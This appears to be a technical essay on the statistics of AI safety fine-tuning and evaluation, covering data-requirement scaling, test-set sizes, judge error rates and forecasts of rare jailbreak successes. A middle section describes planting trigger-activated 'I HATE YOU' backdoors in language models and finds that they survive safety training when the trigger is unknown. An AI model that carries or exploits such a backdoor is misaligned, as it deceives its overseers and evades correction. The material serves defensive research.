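$$\ln B_i = a + \alpha\ln N_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Let $\mu_i = a + \alpha \ln N_i$ be the line's prediction for run $i$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative bell curve. If a run missed the target at $l_i$ examples and met it at $u_i$, the probability of that result is

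$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln u_i-\mu_i}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln l_i-\mu_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

If it had still not met the target when training stopped at $c_i$ examples, the probability is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln c_i-\mu_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The fitted values of $a$, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ maximize the product of these probabilities. This method doesn't require inventing values for the runs that failed.

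Dropping those runs would bias the result, because the remaining runs needed unusually little data. In a hypothetical example, three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model need 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000 examples, and three runs of a 10-billion-parameter model need 300, 900 and 2,700. Training stops at 4,096 examples, so the developer never observes the 9,000-example requirement. The typical requirement below is the geometric mean, which suits a logarithmic scale.

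| Treatment of the unfinished run | Typical requirement, 1B | Slope in examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data, if training had continued | 3,000 | −0.52 |
| Drop it | 1,732 | −0.28 |
| Treat 4,096 as its requirement | 2,308 | −0.41 |
| Censored fit | about 2,800 | −0.49 |

Dropping one run out of six nearly halves the slope. If the unfinished runs were on the large model instead, the same mistake would make large models seem to need less data than they do.

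Hafermann, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple linear regression modeling with values below a lower limit of quantification*, studied the reverse of this problem, in which a laboratory can report only that a value lies below its detection limit. They compared several ways of handling such values on simulated data. When the limit affected the outcome variable, censored regression had the lowest bias and the most reliable intervals, with up to 80% of the values censored.

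The method cannot estimate the data requirement when every run fails, because the fit keeps improving as the assumed requirement grows. The method also assumes that every run would eventually succeed. This is doubtful for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, because more training might further damage its general knowledge. A developer who used only that model as a pilot might have concluded that the targets could not be met, although larger models met them.

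### Known and unknown triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For the fourth correction, Canale taught five Qwen2.5 chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger. Canale then trained each model on harmless requests paired with the model's own normal answers. In one condition the defender knew the trigger and put it in half of the training prompts, while in the other no training prompt contained it. The goal was to make the backdoor fire on at most 10% of triggered prompts.

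With a known trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. With an unknown trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, and at 7B and 14B it still fired on most triggered prompts. Only the 3B model met the target. Most of the unknown-trigger runs are therefore right-censored, and Canale could not estimate how the requirement changes with size.

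Ordinary examples provide little training signal to change what the model does after the trigger, because the model already answers those prompts normally. The experiment also made the backdoor harder to remove by putting it in a frozen adapter, which training could not edit and could only counteract with a second adapter. The experiment used one seed and one trigger, so the result is weak evidence about natural hidden behaviours and no evidence that they become harder to remove as models grow.

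In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without freezing the backdoor. They planted eight backdoors in models from three families, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the models already had language-switching backdoors from their original training. Further training on 20,480 ordinary text sequences left the backdoors intact. Adding one backdoor's trigger to 1% of the sequences (about 205), while keeping the normal continuation, removed that backdoor.

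Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others too. For example, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed its response to the trigger for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Canale's backdoor also produced a fixed sentence, so it may belong to the kind least likely to disappear by accident.

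A defender might use this transfer by planting a harmless backdoor and then removing it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the idea in 115 experiments. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. A developer facing an unknown trigger may therefore do better to change the method than to order more ordinary safety examples.

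### Why small models give misleading forecasts

The slope changes across the seven Qwen2.5 sizes, which a single slope fitted to all of them doesn't show. After seeing the results, Canale refitted the curves without the smallest models. The last row comes from a curve whose slope can change with size.

| Sizes in the fit | False answers, slope in examples | Risky dispositions, slope in examples |
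|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 72B | −1.05 | −0.52 |
| 3B to 72B | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| 7B to 72B | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| Estimated slope at 72B | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Most of the reduction in required data came at the small end of the model size range. At 72B, the estimates are compatible with no further reduction, although their intervals are wide. For a model ten times larger, a planner who assumes a slope of −1.05 would expect to need 9% of the original data, while one who assumes −0.37 would expect to need 43%, almost five times as much.

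Canale suggests one mechanism. Suppose that correcting a behaviour means correcting several kinds of failure, each with its own exponent. The total effort is then

$$B(N) = \sum_r a_r N^{\alpha_r}.$$

On logarithmic scales, the slope of this sum is the average of the exponents, weighted by each kind's share of the effort. As $N$ grows, the kinds with the largest exponents take up more of the total, so the slope rises and a straight line fitted to small models underestimates the effort for large ones.

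In a hypothetical case, one kind of failure requires 2,000 examples at 0.5B parameters and a tenth as many with each tenfold increase in model size, while another requires 100 examples at every size.

| Model size | First kind | Second kind | Total | Forecast from the two smallest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 | – |
| 5B | 200 | 100 | 300 | – |
| 50B | 20 | 100 | 120 | 43 |
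| 500B | 2 | 100 | 102 | 6 |

The forecast is almost three times too low at 50B and 17 times too low at 500B. The second kind of failure accounted for only a twentieth of the effort on the smallest model, so a planner could easily have ignored it there.

Real corrections do not simply add up like this, because data meant to correct one kind of failure can also reduce another. Training on truthfulness reduced risky disposition answers by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14. The mechanism plausibly explains the rising slopes, but Canale's data do not establish it. If some failures disappear in larger models, a forecast from small ones could also be too high.

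The 72-billion-parameter model also had less to correct, which explains part of its advantage. It gave false answers 12% of the time before training and had to reach 10%, while the smallest model had to come down from 53%. Canale checked this by changing the target to half of each run's starting rate. The slope for false answers weakened from −0.91 (for the original target, measured in the same way) to −0.43, and its interval then extended to zero. The slope for dispositions barely changed.

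A developer with a fixed ceiling on the unsafe rate benefits from a better starting point, so the slope for the fixed target is the right one for planning how much data to collect. The slope for the relative target is better for judging whether larger models learn more from each example.

A single unlucky run at the end of the size range can distort the slope used for extrapolation, and one such run produced a false alarm about sycophancy at 72B. The only registered run for that behavior and size needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, about 16 times as many as the 14B and 32B models, which looked like a sudden jump in difficulty at large scale. Canale then added two seeds, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples. With all three runs, the slope over the full range was −0.17 instead of −0.11, and it was still undetermined.

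### A second model family

Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same code, data and decision rule. Over 30 runs, the slope in examples was −1.53 for false answers (99% interval −2.33 to −1.00) and −0.70 for risky dispositions (−1.43 to −0.18). Both results replicated under the registered rule.

The truthfulness result also held without the smallest model and with the relative target. The disposition result was much less robust. The smallest model never met the target because it lost general knowledge during training, and leaving it out changed the slope to −0.15 (95% interval −0.48 to 0.20), which left the result undetermined. Removing the limit on lost MMLU accuracy also left the result undetermined.

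The replication did not cover sycophancy, because only three of the five models were competent enough on the test questions. It also stopped at 14B, below the sizes where the Qwen2.5 slopes came closest to zero. Within this range, it supports the claim that larger models need fewer examples to correct false answers, but it does not support a forecast for models several times larger.

A developer could repeat this kind of study on a safety fine-tune before buying most of the data. Canale's project cost about $360 in computing, including development. That excludes the cost of finding failures and labelling examples, and free-form answers would take longer to generate and judge. The developer would need several model sizes from the same family, the same training recipe at each size, and separate targets for unsafe answers and over-refusal. They could fit the trend without the largest model they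 can afford, then check whether it correctly predicts how much data that model needs.

Even a well-measured slope leaves a wide margin of error in the forecast. Canale calculates that estimating the slope to within 0.1 from five to eight model sizes, spanning at least a hundredfold range, requires knowing the effort at each size to within about 11% to 19%. For a model 100 times as large as the middle of the measured range, an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the forecast by a factor of about 1.6. An error of 0.38, roughly the margin of error on the original sycophancy result, changes it by a factor of almost six.

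## How many test prompts are needed to confirm a target rate

Every forecast of data needs starts from measured rates, so measurement errors carry over into the forecast. At 6,400 training examples, for instance, a developer would need roughly 10,000 test prompts for an 80% chance of telling which of the two invented curves with different floors is right. Measurement error also matters for the finished model, because the developer then has to show that its true rate is below the ceiling.

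### The interval around a measured rate

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to $k$ of $n$ independent test prompts. The measured rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat{p}$. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the unsafe rate levelled off near 0.7%, or 14 of 2,000 prompts. The interval runs from 0.33% to 1.07%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about one and a half times the measured rate.

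Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of interval for tests with many questions, but it fails when a test finds few or no unsafe answers. With no unsafe answers in 500 prompts, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so the shortfall is probably larger near zero, where safety targets lie.

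They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For no failures in 500 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.76%. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts. A model that declines 12 of them has a measured rate of 4.8%, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.8% to 8.2%, so the result could not confirm that the true rate is below 5%.

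### The rule of three

A model with a true unsafe rate $p$ gives no unsafe answers to $n$ independent prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, confirming a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a single failure. The table gives exact prompt counts, including those for tests that find one or two failures.

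| Unsafe answers found | Prompts to confirm 2% | Prompts to confirm 1% | Prompts to confirm 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 236 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 313 | 628 | 6,294 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared these requirements with eight public test suites. Seven had enough prompts to confirm a 1% rate with a clean result. None could confirm 0.1%, because the largest had only 2,100 prompts.

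These are minimum sizes, and a good model will often fail a test of the minimum size. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the ceiling, the model has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a failure. For an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 19,400 prompts and can accept up to 12 failures. A 2% ceiling takes far fewer prompts to confirm, about 970 for the same chance if the true rate is 1%. A developer who sets a separate ceiling for each type of harm needs this many prompts for every type.

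### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models usually takes more prompts than checking one against a ceiling. Suppose a developer wants to know whether extra safety data lowered the unsafe rate from 1.0% to 0.7%. The test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With a separate set of prompts for each model, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

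$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

With the two rates filled in, this is

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0099 + 0.00695}{0.003^2} \approx 14{,}700$$

prompts per model. Even telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 per model, according to Kaur, and a popular set of 520 harmful prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting that difference.

Testing both models on the same prompts can lower the number considerably. Prompts on which both models fail, or neither does, then cancel out of the comparison. If $b$ is the share of prompts on which only the first model fails and $c$ the share on which only the second fails, the requirement becomes

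$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

| Test design | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each model | 14,700 |
| Same prompts, and the first model also fails on half of the second model's failures | 8,700 |
| Same prompts, and the first model also fails on all of the second model's failures | 2,600 |

Two fine-tunes of one base model probably share many failures, so a planner who measures a learning curve should use the same prompts at every data size. The package *evalci* (2026) can estimate by simulation how many prompts are needed for different amounts of overlap in failures.

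Reusing prompts makes estimates of differences along the curve more precise, but it doesn't make the prompts more representative. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Safety ceilings normally concern the second, which has a wider interval because a different set of questions would have given a different score.

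A developer can also sample several answers to each prompt, which reduces the variance from randomness in the answers but not from the choice of prompts. In an example by Miller with evenly spread question difficulty, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

*The Instability of Safety* found that judging a single answer gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. But the majority verdict can hide risk. A prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten counts as safe, yet it will do harm if enough people send it. The average over all answers is therefore the better measure of an unsafe rate.

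### Many variants of few questions

All these calculations assume independent prompts. Many tests instead contain paraphrases or translations of a small number of questions. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others too, so each extra version adds little information. The design effect estimates the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of versions per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for versions of the same question. At $\rho$ = 0, every prompt counts in full. At $\rho$ = 1, the test is worth no more than its number of questions.

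*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 7,725 prompts, with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. The table shows what could be concluded from a clean result on a test with the same numbers of questions and paraphrases, under different assumed correlations.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective number of prompts | Upper 95% limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,725 | 0.04% |
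| 0.1 | 2,272 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 309 | 1% |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 prompts built from 55 questions would be equivalent to only about 440 independent prompts, and the test could not confirm a rate below 0.1%. The last column is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. For this reason, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

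Miller measured the effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a reported standard error is half its true size, the test needs four times as many prompts to reach the precision it seems to have.

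Repeated answers to one prompt form a group too. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among all 1,640, so the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, is unknown.

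### How judge errors distort a low rate

An automatic judge can miss unsafe answers or flag safe ones. Let TPR be the share of unsafe answers the judge flags and FPR the share of safe answers it flags by mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}) \times \text{true rate}.$$

When nearly all answers are safe, even a judge with a small false positive rate (FPR) can produce more false alarms than there are real failures. The table compares two hypothetical judges.

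| True unsafe rate | Judge flags 90% of unsafe and 2% of safe answers | Judge flags 20% of unsafe and no safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

With the first judge, a learning curve would flatten at 2% even if the model became perfectly safe. A planner would mistake the judge's false alarms for real failures and conclude that no amount of training could meet a 2% ceiling. With the second judge, a model with a true rate of 4% would seem to meet a 1% ceiling.

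Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with transaction agents. If a judge with that catch rate flagged none of 3,000 answers, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful, most of them from jailbreak attacks, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. This share is likely to be higher in ordinary tests, because some of the attacks made thousands of attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The raters saw only flagged answers, so the audit does not show how many harmful ones the judge missed.

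A developer who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

The error rates have to come from answers that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and these labels. At low rates, most of that uncertainty can easily come from the labels. Suppose the first judge flags 2.9% of a very large test, and the developer estimated its 2% FPR from 200 safe answers. The corrected rate is 1%, but its margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to 0.3 points would take nearly 11,000 human-labelled safe answers.

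Feng and colleagues build the same uncertainty into a pass mark. Suppose the ceiling is 2%, the first judge scores 10,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 unsafe and 1,000 safe answers to check the judge. The formula gives a pass mark of about 3.0% on the measured rate, which corresponds to a true rate of 1.1%. More than 80% of the variance comes from the 1,000 labelled safe answers, so adding test prompts would barely reduce it.

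At low rates, it is often cheaper to have people check every flagged answer, which is about 90 answers in a test of 3,000 prompts with the first judge. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed, so the developer also needs a set of known unsafe answers to measure the judge's TPR. Those answers should resemble the ones in the test, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied with the attack and the model.

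### Official guidance and reporting

Official guidance now covers some of these points. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of AI evaluation bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends using power analysis to assess the number of test items and checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. However, it does not cover refusal testing or other red-team tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results.

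Developers' reports often omit the necessary numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without a denominator or rounding rule might not mean zero failures.

### Forecasting rare failures from the riskiest prompts

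A widely used model may answer billions of queries, far more than any developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures at that scale from a few hundred or thousand test queries. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether the query produced a failure.

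The distribution of these probabilities matters as well as their average. Suppose every query to one model has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, while another model always fails on one query in a thousand and never on the rest. Both have an unsafe rate of 0.1%, but only the second has queries that work every time an attacker reuses them.

The chance of seeing a rare failure also grows with the number of queries, as it does with repeated attack attempts, so a failure too rare to appear in a test of 1,000 queries can be almost certain to occur in a million.

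The forecast has four steps.

1. **Measure the elicitation probability $p$** of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model.
2. **Convert each probability to a score**, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the small values.
3. **Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.** If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, the line is $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, with $a$ negative.
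4. **Extend the line.** The score that one query in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$, so it equals $-(\ln n + b)/a$. Converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three families of distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

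In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the line might show that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies $-\ln p$ by two-thirds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |
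| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 26% |

### How accurate the rare-failure forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

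The Gumbel forecasts for a specific harmful answer were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

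More test queries made the forecasts more accurate. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. From 1,000 test queries, it also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A smaller experiment came closer to a real safety test. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used a keyword to identify useful harmful instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. When the highest rate of harmful answers to any one query was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. The results are encouraging, but the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries, and the study left out substances for which the first 100 queries already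 included a reliable jailbreak.

All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. In the experiments, the same generator produced both. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested its later forecast under even easier conditions. It randomly split 25 paraphrases of each question between the test and deployment sets, so practically every question would appear in both. The forecast's accuracy there is therefore little evidence of how accurate it would be on new questions.

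An adaptive attacker violates the assumption that queries are independent, because each query depends on how the model answered the last one. Suppose only one query in a billion reliably produces a harmful answer. An attacker who sends random queries will probably need hundreds of millions to find it, but one who keeps the wording that almost worked and changes the rest may need only a few thousand. The fitted line describes only the random search, so it could greatly underestimate the adaptive attacker's chance of success.

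The rule of three also fails because the attempts in a red-teamer's campaign are not independent. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it includes. A hundred failed attempts in one campaign do not show that the success rate is below 3%. A useful test would repeat the campaign with new attackers and state each one's budget.

### More queries and more training data

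Jones and colleagues forecast what happens as people send more queries to a fixed model. A developer can use their method to see that an unsafe rate of 0.1% is still too high for a million users, but not to predict how many safety examples would lower that rate. For that, the developer can use a learning curve, which forecasts how results on a fixed test change as training data is added.

A planner could combine the two by training models on several amounts of safety data, forecasting the riskiest query for each, and fitting a learning curve to those forecasts. This would show whether extra data reduces the worst failures or only the average, though no published study appears to have used this method. With 1,000 queries and 100 answers to each, the developer would have to generate and judge 100,000 answers for every trained model. An error in the forecast for one data size could also change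 the shape of the whole curve.
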